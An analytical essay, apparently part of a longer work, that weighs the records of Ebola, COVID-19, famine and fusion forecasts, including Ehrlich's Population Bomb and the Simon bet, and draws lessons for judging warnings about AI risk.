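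The aid that the projection helped prompt arrived late. Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients* repeats a *New York Times* finding that nine of the eleven units built by the American military in Liberia never saw an Ebola patient. According to KFF's *With Many U.S.-Built Ebola Treatment Units Empty, Health Officials Draw Lessons*, many officials told the newspaper that residents' own inexpensive measures had done far more. Tolbert Nyenswah, who led the Liberian government's response, defended the programme in WGBH's *What should Liberia do with its empty Ebola treatment units* (2015), saying that Liberia was asking for the units when construction started. He has a point, since nobody in September could have known that the peak had just passed. But the soldiers were responding to data from August, and the epidemic declined before they finished building.

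### COVID-19 and Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Imperial College London (2020) published *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, now known as Report 9. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything to slow the spread. The report also includes scenarios in which governments act. With a reproduction number of 2.6, it projected 550,000 British deaths if nobody acted and between 12,000 and 120,000 with measures, depending on which ones the government chose and how full intensive care got before it imposed them.

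These are all conditional projections. The modellers did not give a probability for any of the conditions, so neither the half million nor the 12,000 was a forecast of what would happen in Britain. One reader of a statistics blog objected that the condition behind the 2.2 million no longer held when the report came out, because American firms and school districts were already closing on their own. That is a fair complaint about headlines that presented the number as a prediction, but a government deciding whether to act still needs to know what would happen if nobody acted.

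The projection of 2.2 million American deaths assumed no measures against the disease. Measures were taken, so the outcome cannot directly test the projection, but it can show whether the figure was absurd. Two years later, about a million Americans, or 0.3% of the population, had died of the disease despite all the measures and a vaccine. Compared with that, 2.2 million deaths with neither looks quite reasonable.

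The epidemic also stopped while most people could still be infected. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports an estimate by Imperial researchers that 3.2% to 4.0% of people in eleven European countries had caught the virus by 4 May. If the initial reproduction number was 2.5, 4% immunity would lower it only to 2.4. Changes in behaviour must account for most of the remaining fall.

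The same researchers estimated that the measures had saved 3.1 million lives in those countries by 4 May. Government orders could have saved all of those lives only if, without the orders, Europeans would have carried on as normal while more than three million of them died in a few weeks. The people in the worked example are more cautious than that, even though they have no government. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the orders achieved, but it may be a decent guide to what ordered and voluntary caution achieved together.

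The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, instead forecast what would actually happen, including how many hospital beds each American state would need over the next four months. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, checked its predictions of 31 March for intensive-care beds in three states. The New York forecast was far too high and later too low. The New Jersey forecast was accurate at first and then too low, and in California IHME predicted a peak that never came. These errors can't be excused by saying that the response differed from what was assumed, because IHME was supposed to predict the response. Its errors went in both directions, which doesn't fit the idea that modellers always exaggerate.

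### Ioannidis against the modellers, and against himself

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford known for his work on unreliable research, wrote that critique with two statisticians in June 2020. They cited forecasts that had been far too high. New York's governor had expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died.

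Ioannidis and colleagues blame forecasting failures on, among other things, poor early data, the assumption that everyone mixes evenly, and small errors that compound in the models. They also suspect that extreme forecasts are more likely to reach the public. They write that "immediate better-safe-than-sorry responses are legitimate" until the facts are in, but they criticize leaders who go on trusting an extreme forecast after better evidence has arrived.

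*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* is less careful in its list of older failures. For British swine flu, modellers predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths, and 457 people died. But the paper also cites a prediction of up to 150,000 deaths from foot-and-mouth disease. The source for that figure is about BSE in sheep, and its lower bound was 50, close to what happened. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who disclosed that he had worked with one of Imperial's modellers, answered examples like these in general terms in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. He wrote that an upper bound will usually be higher than the outcome, as it is meant to be. That defends the BSE forecast but not the swine flu one, whose lower bound was too high.

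Gelman also noticed that the critique left out Ioannidis's own record. In *A fiasco in the making* (Ioannidis, 2020), a March essay for the medical news site STAT, Ioannidis had complained that governments were acting without reliable data. Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths* quotes the calculation that made the essay notorious. If 1% of Americans (about 3.3 million people) caught the virus and 0.3% of them died, about 10,000 people would die. Ioannidis wrote that without tests, people might have noticed only that the flu was a bit worse than average that year.

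The death toll two years later was about a hundred times his figure of 10,000. His fatality rate was somewhat low, but most of the error came from assuming that only 1% of the population would be infected. In the standard model, an epidemic with a reproduction number of 2.5 doesn't stop at 1% unless people change their behaviour drastically and keep it up. Ioannidis criticised the models for their assumptions, but his own low figure depended on a very large response, and his essay warned of the harm that a large response might do.

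He later said that the 10,000 was only the optimistic end of a range that ran up to 40 million deaths worldwide, and Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* defended him on those grounds. The calculation does begin with "if", and the essay stressed uncertainty. But he called his fatality rate a "mid-range guess" and described the pessimistic case as one "which I do not espouse". On 9 April he dropped the conditional and gave an "informed estimate" of fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season. That forecast was badly wrong, and he has since called himself a fool for making it.

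Many of his objections to the models were sound, but he was still further from the truth than Report 9, because finding faults in one estimate does not support a lower one. Similarly, a risk skeptic who finds a flaw in an argument for AI catastrophe needs a separate reason to believe that the risk is close to zero.

### Telling the two readings apart

The skeptics' reading has support from both epidemics. The largest projections held behaviour fixed, and behaviour changed. Georgia may be the best American example. The hospital's modellers expected reopening to bring a disaster, and one likely reason it didn't is that many people stayed careful after the state stopped requiring it. If people adapt to danger this reliably, a model that leaves out adaptation will nearly always be too gloomy. (The same argument is central to the dispute over Ehrlich's predicted famines, where the adaptation came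 from farmers and plant breeders.)

Proponents can point to Britain, where the government told people to avoid non-essential contact on the day Imperial College London published Report 9. The government has since said that the report informed its policy. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues say that the CDC's Ebola projections helped persuade American officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. Ten countries had given about $2.2 billion by March 2015. They also quote the view that events closely matched the projections that assumed intervention. However, they were a CDC team reviewing the CDC's own work, and the projections covered several intervention scenarios, so one was likely to come close.

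The readings make different predictions about timing and place. If forecasts drive the response, people should change their behaviour soon after a warning, even where few have died. If people react to what they see, their behaviour should track local deaths, with or without a published projection. If a model is wrong about the disease, the epidemic's growth should slow even where people did little or acted late.

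In Liberia, cases peaked before the CDC published its projections, which suggests that people were reacting to what they saw. But health workers had been warning Liberians for months, so ordinary warnings still mattered. The building programme is the clearest case of people acting on the CDC's numbers, and its facilities treated 28 patients. Britain is harder to classify because in mid-March ministers had Report 9 and could also see overwhelmed Italian hospitals on television.

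It is hard to measure the effect of an epidemic response by comparing places. *Decreased Ebola Transmission after Rapid Response to Outbreaks in Remote Areas* describes nine rural outbreaks in Liberia in which transmission fell by 94% after response teams arrived, but there were no similar outbreaks without teams to compare them with, and small clusters often die out. Governments also tend to act hardest where an outbreak looks worst, so a simple comparison can make a strong response look useless. For COVID-19, Imperial College London's *Coronavirus pandemic could have caused 40 million deaths if left unchecked* makes a prediction that can be checked. In its model, 38.7 million lives are saved if all countries act when weekly deaths reach 0.2 per 100,000 people, compared with 30.7 million if they wait until 1.6 per 100,000. If countries that acted late did no worse than early ones with similar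 age profiles and wealth, that would be evidence against the model.

Sierra Leone is the closest thing in the Ebola record to a case where the response was too slow, and the outcome there exceeded the CDC's projection. Researchers still disagree about what would have happened without help. Funk and colleagues cite an estimate that hospital beds prevented more than 50,000 cases in Sierra Leone, whereas the CDC had projected only 7,600 cases by late December with no new beds. The periods don't match exactly, but the two models imply very different epidemics. Any claim about how many people a warning saved depends on estimates like these.

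For AI, whether people react to a forecast or to visible harm matters more than how much credit modellers deserve overall. Skeptics who expect AI to cause small accidents long before large ones can reasonably count on people to adapt without a forecaster. Proponents who expect no such early harm need a warning to prompt people to adapt, as early deaths did in Liberia.

### What a record of false alarms justifies

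Expert warnings about outbreaks can be useful even when most of them are false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outbreaks would become disasters if nobody acted, and that experts warn about 45 of those 50 and 285 of the 950 harmless ones. About 86% of their warnings are then false alarms, but an outbreak they warn about has about a 14% chance of becoming a disaster if nobody acts, compared with 5% for outbreaks overall. Some people conclude from swine flu and Ebola that experts always predict disaster and can be ignored, but a government that ignored every warning in this example would be unprepared for 45 disasters it had been warned about.

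False alarms make a warning weaker evidence, but it is worthless only if experts warn about harmless outbreaks as often as they warn about dangerous ones. A list of false alarms isn't enough to establish that. Whether a 14% chance justifies action depends on how the harm from acting compares with the harm it might prevent, as it did in February 2020.

Modellers, for their part, are tempted to count every disaster that didn't happen as one they prevented. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that its September figures showed what could happen "if nothing were done". This is correct, but if it were the whole defence, no outcome in Liberia could have counted against the model. The Sierra Leone figure is more useful for judging the CDC because the response cannot explain an outcome that was worse than the projection for no action.

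## The Population Bomb: growth that came and famine that did not

The CDC projected how Ebola would spread if nobody responded. Paul Ehrlich made a bolder prediction, that mass starvation would come whatever anybody did. *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) opened by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. *Earth Read-Out* (1969), a review in the Detroit underground newspaper *Fifth Estate*, quotes the first edition's forecast that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" and that no crash programme could stop it.

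In the revised edition of 1971, Ehrlich extended the period in which he expected the deaths from one decade to two, "the 1970s and 1980s". He still wrote that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate", though he acknowledged that growing more food could save many lives for a while.

Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist, known to his colleagues for research on butterflies and flowering plants. According to Smithsonian Magazine, readers at first ignored the book, which came out in May 1968. The Conversation reports that it went through 20 reprints by 1971 and sold more than two million copies, and that Ehrlich appeared over 20 times on Johnny Carson's television show.

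### From falling death rates to famine

Ehrlich started from the success of medicine. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, 22 people in every thousand died in 1945. The insecticide DDT arrived the next year and killed the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and by 1954 the death rate had fallen to 10. Similar campaigns worked across the poor countries, but people there kept having as many children as before. With 30 births and 10 deaths per thousand, a population grows by 2% a year and doubles in 35 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.02), which was Ehrlich's figure for the world.

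Ehrlich expected the population to keep growing because over 40% of the people in poor countries were under 15 and would soon have children. Industrial countries had gone through a *demographic transition*, a shift from high to low population growth, but he saw "no sign" of one anywhere else.

Food per person changes each year by roughly the growth rate of food production minus the growth rate of population. Ehrlich believed that food production in poor countries had kept up with population until about 1958 and then fallen behind. In 1966 the world's population grew by 2% and its food production did not grow at all, so there was 2% less food per person. If every year had been like 1966, food per person would have fallen by 18% in a decade.

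He thought imports could not make up the difference. The United States had sent India nine million tons of wheat in 1966, a quarter of the American crop, but he did not think it could send aid on the scale that would be needed. He expected Canada, Australia and Argentina to sell to countries that could pay, and the Soviet Union to be a buyer itself.

That left what he called the "death rate solution". If people did not lower the birth rate, famine, disease or war would raise the death rate to match it. He expected at least ten million people a year to starve in the 1970s, most of them children, and far more by the end of the century.

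The argument has five steps: rapid growth, no fall in birth rates, lagging harvests, inadequate imports and mass death. Someone in 1968 who thought each step 80% likely, given the earlier ones, should have put the chance of all five at 33%, but Ehrlich wrote as though all five were certain.

### How each step turned out

The calorie and death rate figures below come from *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, a hostile obituary in the libertarian magazine Reason. The other figures are rounded from United Nations population estimates and historians' estimates of famine deaths.

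| Step | What Ehrlich expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth | Doubling in about 35 years | Doubled in about 43 years |
| Birth rates | No sign of a transition in poor countries | World average fell from about 5 children per woman to about 2.3 |
| Food | Production falls far behind population | Calories per person rose by more than a third |
| Imports | Too small to fill the gap | No gap of the expected size appeared |
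| World death rate | Substantial increase | Fell from 12 to 8 per 1,000 people |
| Starvation in the 1970s | At least 10 million deaths a year | Roughly 3 to 4 million famine deaths in the whole decade |

The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968. At Ehrlich's doubling time of 35 years, it would have reached seven billion in 2003. The actual population that year was about 6.4 billion, so the projection was only 9% too high, and the world passed seven billion in 2011. The gap has widened since, because the same rate gives 11 billion people in 2026, and there are 8.3 billion. Ehrlich never promised that the rate would last, and he called endless doubling an "absurd assumption" that he made to show where it would lead.

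He published his book in the year the world's population growth rate peaked, at about 2.1%. To alarm his readers, he listed how the population's doubling time had shrunk from a thousand years to 200, then 80, then 35, but it has lengthened ever since.

The world's population was young, so it kept growing for a long time even though women were having far fewer children. When 40% of a country's people are children and few are old, births will exceed deaths for decades even if each couple has only two children. Ehrlich was right about this, and it is the main reason his forecast of population growth was so accurate.

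The famine forecast is harder to score. The worst famine of the century, in China between 1959 and 1961, came before the book and killed an estimated 15 million to more than 40 million people. The deadliest famines of the 1970s were in Cambodia and Bangladesh. In the 1980s famine killed perhaps one to two million people, many of them in Ethiopia. The total for the 1990s depends mostly on North Korea's death toll, which is uncertain.

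War or government policy caused much of this hunger, and neither is a step in Ehrlich's argument. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the years around it. Floods had put farm labourers out of work while the price of rice soared.

Ehrlich could have objected that he was counting more than famine deaths. Starving people usually die of a disease they would have survived if well fed, and he wanted to include those deaths. Around 1970, some 17 million children under five died every year. Health agencies estimate that undernourishment has contributed to close to half of such deaths in more recent years. If it contributed to half of them around 1970 too, that was about eight million children a year, not far from his ten million.

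But this defence abandons most of the forecast. Ehrlich cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year. On that count, his minimum for the 1970s was no worse than what was already happening, and "hundreds of millions" described a terrible situation that would continue. He also predicted that things would get much worse, and the death rate tests that without any dispute over definitions. A young population can make a death rate look low, but life expectancy does not have this problem. Reason reports that it rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023.

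Reason also reports that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. The second figure looks like the United Nations estimate for the whole world, which includes rich countries, so the real fall was a little smaller. The number of undernourished people fell from something like 950 million to about 670 million, while the world's population more than doubled.

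### The feedbacks, and how many were visible in 1968

The world's population is now about 2.4 times its 1968 level and calories per person are up by about a third, so the total food supply has roughly tripled. It has grown by about 2% a year, the same rate of population growth that Ehrlich thought would outrun the food supply.

It also suggests how much each feedback contributed. If population had gone on doubling every 35 years and farmers had produced the same amount of food as they did, food per person today would be about what it was in 1968. On this rough reckoning, better harvests prevented the famine and falling birth rates made people better fed than before. (The sum is a little unfair to Ehrlich's critics, since a larger population would have had more farmers and bought more food.)

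The harvests grew largely because of new varieties of wheat and rice, a change known as the Green Revolution. Traditional wheat is tall, and with a lot of fertilizer it grew heavy heads of grain and fell over before the harvest. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug, working in Mexico, crossed it with a short Japanese variety to produce plants that could use the fertilizer and stay upright. The new plants were also less sensitive to the length of the day, so wheat bred in Mexico would grow in India.

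Ehrlich discussed these crops in the revised edition, writing that even those most involved with the Green Revolution thought it could buy "only a decade or two". This contradicts his forecast, because two decades from 1968 would have taken the world through the 1970s and most of the 1980s without the famines he had called inevitable. Good evidence for the crops already existed when the first edition appeared. India had imported 18,000 tons of Mexican seed wheat in 1966. In March 1968, American agricultural economists judged that India could raise its grain output by 5% a year over the next three years, and an American aid official coined the phrase "Green Revolution" in a speech the same month.

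Prices are a second feedback. When food becomes scarce, its price rises, so farmers plant more. Ehrlich noticed that food prices in poor countries were rising and that farmers were starting to farm poorer land. He listed both as signs of an approaching crisis, but they were also signs that people were responding to it.

He came even closer to seeing it in his account of 1969. World food production did not grow that year, largely, he explained, because rich countries had cut back on purpose after failing to sell their surplus from the year before. A few pages later he wrote that America's surpluses were "long gone". But countries that cut production on purpose still have spare capacity. The United States was then paying its farmers to leave tens of millions of acres unplanted, and they planted much of that land after the price of wheat roughly tripled between 1972 and 1974.

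Trade had just been severely tested when the monsoon failed in much of India in 1965. Time magazine reported that the harvest would come in below 75 million tons, down from 88 million the year before, with 12 million more people to feed, and that grain prices had risen 30% in a few months. The American wheat that Ehrlich mentions came in response, and India got through two terrible harvests without millions of deaths. Ehrlich worried, reasonably, that India depended on imports that might not come the next time, but the most recent case had gone against his prediction.

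The fall in birth rates was the hardest change to foresee in 1968. It was well under way in Taiwan and South Korea, but both were small, and a forecaster could fairly have doubted that India or Brazil would follow. Ehrlich dismissed such declines, comparing people who welcomed a falling birth rate to someone who expects spring because 22 December was two degrees warmer than the 21st. One of his examples of a hopeless case was Costa Rica, where the birth rate had already fallen from the high forties per thousand at the start of the decade to 41 in 1966, and it kept falling.

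Better seed, rising prices and trade were all visible when Ehrlich wrote *The Population Bomb*, and he mentioned all three. His mistake was to assume that each would soon reach its limit and that population growth would not.

### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought Ehrlich was wrong about scarcity in general. He believed that a shortage raises the price of a material, which leads people to look for new deposits, thriftier methods and substitutes until the material is cheaper than before. Ehrlich had said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. Simon offered to accept that bet or, more realistically, to let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away.

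In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 notionally invested in each and a term of ten years. The loser would pay the difference between $1,000 and the value of the same quantities of metal in 1990, after removing inflation:

payment = $1,000 − value in 1990, at 1980 prices

Ehrlich would pay Simon if the result was positive, and Simon would pay Ehrlich if it was negative. The terms favoured Ehrlich, who could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss was unlimited.

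In October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. The basket of five metals had fallen by that amount, or about 58%, to $423.93. All five metals were cheaper after inflation, even though the world's population had grown by more than 800 million over the decade.

Simon was also lucky. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about 60% of the other ten-year periods since 1900. Yet metals did not become steadily more expensive over the century. Both can be true because prices can rise slightly in most decades and crash in a few. A metal that rises by 10% in six decades and falls by 25% in four ends the century 44% cheaper, even though someone betting on a rise each decade would have won six times out of ten.

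Simon's win is weak evidence for his theory, because he would have won the same bet in about four out of ten decades, even in a century that suited the theory. The long record of prices is better evidence, and it supports him more strongly than the bet does. Neither is much evidence about famine, because food has no substitute in the way that optical fibre can replace copper wire. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen environmental trends. He refused because he wanted to bet on how well people lived, not on the state of the atmosphere or the soil.

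### From Ehrlich to Yudkowsky

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. He was nearly right about how fast the population would grow over the next generation, and he was right that the Soviet Union would need to import food, which it did on a huge scale from 1972. Reason magazine therefore went too far in saying he was never right. It called him a "reverse Cassandra", whose prophecies were false and widely believed, and even counted the rise to 8.3 billion people against him. He had said the population would grow, so the rise refutes only his claim that the world could not feed the growing population.

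The obituary does not mention AI, but other writers had already compared fears of AI to fears of overpopulation. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argues that building an AI smarter than people would most likely kill everyone. It quotes their gloomiest sentences together to suggest that either man could have written both. It also argues that both are fatalists who are too attached to their reputations ever to admit a mistake.

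James Lewis's essay for CSIS covers a longer list of warnings. He recalls that in 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, and replies that we have entered the age of obesity instead. India's worst food crisis in two decades began the following year, so the magazine's warning was not foolish in the short term. Lewis does accept that nuclear war is a real threat to human existence. If one technology can pose such a threat, the failure of the other warnings cannot show that none does, so he needs a reason to group AI with overpopulation instead of with nuclear weapons.

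People who argue that AI is dangerous can reply that Ehrlich's failed forecast does not refute a different argument. He was wrong because farmers and parents changed their behavior, and whether anything similar would save people from a dangerous AI is a separate question. The two men's similar tone is very weak evidence, because someone who correctly foresaw an unstoppable disaster would also sound fatalistic.

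In 1968 Ehrlich argued from a simple mechanism, saw what might interfere with it, and dismissed each possibility in a sentence or two. When someone arguing for AI risk does the same, a reader who knows Ehrlich's record should lower the stated probability. How much to lower it depends on the quality of the dismissals, so the reader still has to examine the argument closely.

To its credit, Pessimists Archive does briefly examine the argument about AI itself. Yudkowsky had compared fighting a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing a top chess program. The article objects that chess, unlike the real world, is a closed game that a computer can practise against itself millions of times. It also says he assumes that intelligence has no diminishing returns. A reader replied in the comments that returns probably do diminish somewhere, and the question is whether that happens before or after AI is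 capable enough to be dangerous. This is a good reply, and the same point applied to epidemics. Neither the objections nor the reply depends on whether Ehrlich was right.

According to the article, Ehrlich still believed in old age that his only error was in the timing. Its best point is to ask for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit that *he* was wrong. Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe should be able to give such a date. Without one, each year without a catastrophe can only postpone the forecast, as the revised edition of *The Population Bomb* postponed the famines.

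Pessimists Archive quotes something close to a dated claim. Yudkowsky wrote that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they should reach around 2028. That phrase is too vague for the children's survival to clearly refute the forecast. Suppose it means 50%, and that a skeptic would have said 99.9%. If the children are alive and well in 2028, the likelihood ratio is about 2 in the skeptic's favour, which would raise an undecided person's confidence in the skeptic's view only from 50% to 67%.

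Proponents also object that lists like Lewis's leave out the warnings that came true. For example, organisations that monitor hunger warned repeatedly from late 2010 of a disaster in Somalia, and the famine of 2011 killed about a quarter of a million people. Such warnings cover one region and a few months, and they rest on current data about rainfall, grain prices and children's weight. Their success is little evidence for a forecast about the whole world over two decades, so adding them to Lewis's list would make it fairer but barely strengthen the case for Ehrlich's. They do show that people who predict famine are sometimes right.

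### Whether the warning prompted the remedy

Ehrlich's defenders can argue that the famines did not come because people heeded the alarm, much as Liberians changed their burials. Forty years after the book came out, Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who worked on it with him, wrote that it had launched a worldwide debate and was still useful "despite its flaws" (reproduced by the Environment & Society Portal).

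*The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968, too late to have led to the new crops or to India's plan to raise its farm output. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began their wheat programme in 1943, and Borlaug joined it a year later. The institute in the Philippines that bred the new rice opened in 1960 and released its best-known variety in 1966. In late 1965 India's food minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, flew to Washington to ask for grain. Time reported that he promised India would spend $11 billion on fertilizer, machinery, irrigation and better seed to raise farm output by nearly half by 1971. India harvested about 108 million tons of grain in the 1970–71 season, almost 50% more than in the drought year and 23% more than in the good year before the drought.

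Earlier warnings have a much better claim to have helped. In 1959 a team of 13 American agricultural experts, working for the Ford Foundation at the Indian government's request, reported that India would be short 28 million tons of grain a year by 1966. According to Time, they said that millions might starve unless the country changed course drastically. The following year, India started an intensive farming programme in selected districts with the foundation's help. The crisis came when predicted, although a drought set it off, and the officials who had to deal with it already had seed and a plan.

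The Ford Foundation's warning was a conditional projection, with a date, a quantity and a list of recommended actions. If India had done nothing and grain had still been plentiful in 1966, the experts would have been wrong. Ehrlich's forecast was unconditional. He had said that no programme could bring about the good outcome, so he can't claim it as a success. At most he could say that his alarm did some good even though it was false.

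The timing also supports the skeptics more generally. Farmers and plant breeders were responding to hunger and high prices they could see, and to fairly sober warnings from people who knew about farming, and did not need to be told that civilisation was ending. Hunger comes on gradually, and a bad harvest in one state is a warning to the rest. As with epidemics, this is reassuring about AI only if AI also does visible harm before the danger becomes severe.

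### The cost of a false alarm

Ehrlich's influence, if he had any, was on birth control. In the book, he called for it at home and abroad, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and argued that the United States should have helped India carry out a proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children.

India came close to making sterilisation compulsory during the state of emergency that Indira Gandhi declared in 1975. Officials had sterilisation quotas to fill. They withheld pay, licences and housing from people who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. Doctors carried out about eight million sterilisations in one year. China limited most couples to one child from about 1980 and enforced the rule with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations.

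Pessimists Archive gives Ehrlich too much of the blame when it says that these policies resulted from his ideas. India's family planning programme began in 1952, and the Chinese policy's leading scientific advocate, a missile engineer named Song Jian, took his methods from other Western writers, who had built computer models of a world running out of resources. Many respectable people and institutions shared Ehrlich's alarm, but he was the most famous of them, and he endorsed compulsion in print before either government used it on this scale.

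Ehrlich's forecast of famine in the 1970s did not support a policy of preventing births, because most of the people who were going to starve had already been born, as he said himself. In terms of the rule for precautions from February 2020, p × s × L > C, he put the chance of disaster, p, close to 1 and the loss, L, at hundreds of millions of lives, but the share of that loss that birth control could prevent in time, s, was close to zero. The measures seemed justified because the danger was so large, and few people asked how much they would reduce it.

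People who propose drastic action on AI should have to answer that question too. In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to track the sale of advanced chips and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike if necessary. He thought the six-month pause proposed in an open letter that year was too weak. Pessimists Archive replies that even that pause would cause deaths that new drugs could have prevented. It doesn't estimate how many, and delaying the largest AI models by six months would probably have caused few. An airstrike that started a war could kill a great many people. A false alarm does more harm when people act on it in ways they can't undo, so the harder a measure is to reverse, the stronger the case for it has to be.

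China shows how hard it can be to reverse a fall in births. Its fertility fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three by 1979, before the one-child rule began. The government allowed a second child in 2016 and a third in 2021, but births kept falling. Reason reports that on current trends China's population will shrink by more than half by 2100. The one-child rule probably caused only part of the decline, since South Korea and Taiwan never had such a rule and have even fewer births per woman.

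## Fusion power: seventy years of missed dates

Fusion researchers have spent seventy years predicting electricity from the reaction that powers the sun, but like the disaster Ehrlich predicted, it has not come. An old joke says that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Some people who doubt that human-level AI is near tell the same joke about AI, so it matters why the fusion dates were wrong and whether AI dates are likely to be wrong for the same reasons.

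### What a fusion plant has to achieve

Fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei join. Most reactor designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because that mixture reacts most easily. It must still reach about 100 million degrees, where it is a *plasma*, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. Because the plasma would lose its heat to any wall it touched, a *tokamak* holds it in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. A laser machine instead crushes a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

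Physicists track progress with a product of three quantities:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Density is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, and confinement time measures how long the plasma keeps its heat. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how density, confinement time and temperature together determine the *gain*, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A machine can make up for low density with a longer confinement time. However, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) warns that density and confinement time cannot make up for the wrong temperature, so a high triple product, which is the three quantities multiplied together, can mislead.

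A gain above 1 means that the fuel released more energy than it received, but a plant could still have no electricity to sell, because lasers and magnets draw far more power than reaches the fuel. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), the physicist John Holdren, formerly President Obama's science adviser, compares the electricity that the two best machines could have produced with the electricity they used. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds in 2023, about a third of the heating power that went into the plasma. That would have made about 7 megawatts of electricity, a seventieth of the roughly 500 megawatts the machine was drawing. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, reached a gain of 4.13 in April 2025. By Holdren's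 estimate, that shot would have produced about an eightieth of the electricity it used.

These factors make the remaining gap look somewhat larger than it is. JET's copper magnets wasted power that superconducting magnets would save, and the US government built NIF for weapons research. NIF's lasers turn only about 0.5% of their electricity into light on the target, and lasers with an efficiency of 10% would cut the shortfall from a factor of 80 to a factor of 4. But a plant would also have to fire about ten times a second, whereas NIF manages about two shots a day, and its fuel pellets, which cost about $10,000 each when Holdren last checked, would have to cost a few cents.

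### Forecasts and what followed

At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. According to Hackaday (2021), researchers in the 1950s assumed that fusion was "only a few years away", until their pinch machines failed. A pinch machine runs an electric current through a plasma to squeeze it, but the plasma buckles and escapes. In January 1958 British physicists announced that a pinch machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion, but they withdrew the claim in May.

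By 1971 confidence had returned. Richard Post, who worked on fusion at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, predicted the first applications in the 1980s and a full economic role by 1990 in *Fusion*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Post, 1971). He called himself an optimist and saw "no reason to wait for our grandchildren to finish the job".

| Year | Forecast | What followed |
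|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Controlled fusion energy by 1975 | JET first exceeded a megawatt in 1991, briefly |
| 1971 | First applications in the 1980s | None |
| 1976 | Demonstration reactor in 1998, given enough money | The money did not come, and nobody built it |
| 2006 | First plasma in the ITER tokamak in 2016 | Research now due to start in 2034 |
| 2009 | Ignition at NIF by 2012 | Ignition in December 2022 |
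| 2021 | Net electricity from Helion's prototype in 2024 | Not achieved as of September 2026 |

ITER is a very large tokamak that the European Union, the United States, China and four other partners are building in southern France. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, first plasma was due in ten years. In 2024, a new schedule put the start of research ten years away. The comparison is slightly unfair because the new schedule replaces a token first plasma with a more complete machine. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the real purpose of the project, slipped from 2035 to 2039.

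NIF reached ignition in 2022, ten years after its target date. Its shot of 5 December had a gain of 1.5, the first above 1 in any controlled fusion experiment. By May 2026 it had achieved ignition ten times, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*. Anyone who had concluded in 2012 that NIF would never reach ignition would also have been wrong.

Helion, an American company backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, said that its prototype Polaris would demonstrate net electricity, more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. Polaris only began operating late that year. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company has since reduced the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which any amount of electricity would satisfy. Helion explained that "net electricity" was poorly defined, although the rest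 of the industry uses the term.

Helion has also scaled back its next target. It has a contract to supply Microsoft, and in February 2026 its chief executive told POWER Magazine (*Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*) that he still aimed to put reliable power on the grid by 2028. Over the summer another executive said the company's first plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. The company now promises only "initial operations" that year, with full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Two plasma physicists published papers this year arguing that Helion's approach probably cannot work as described. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than they assume.

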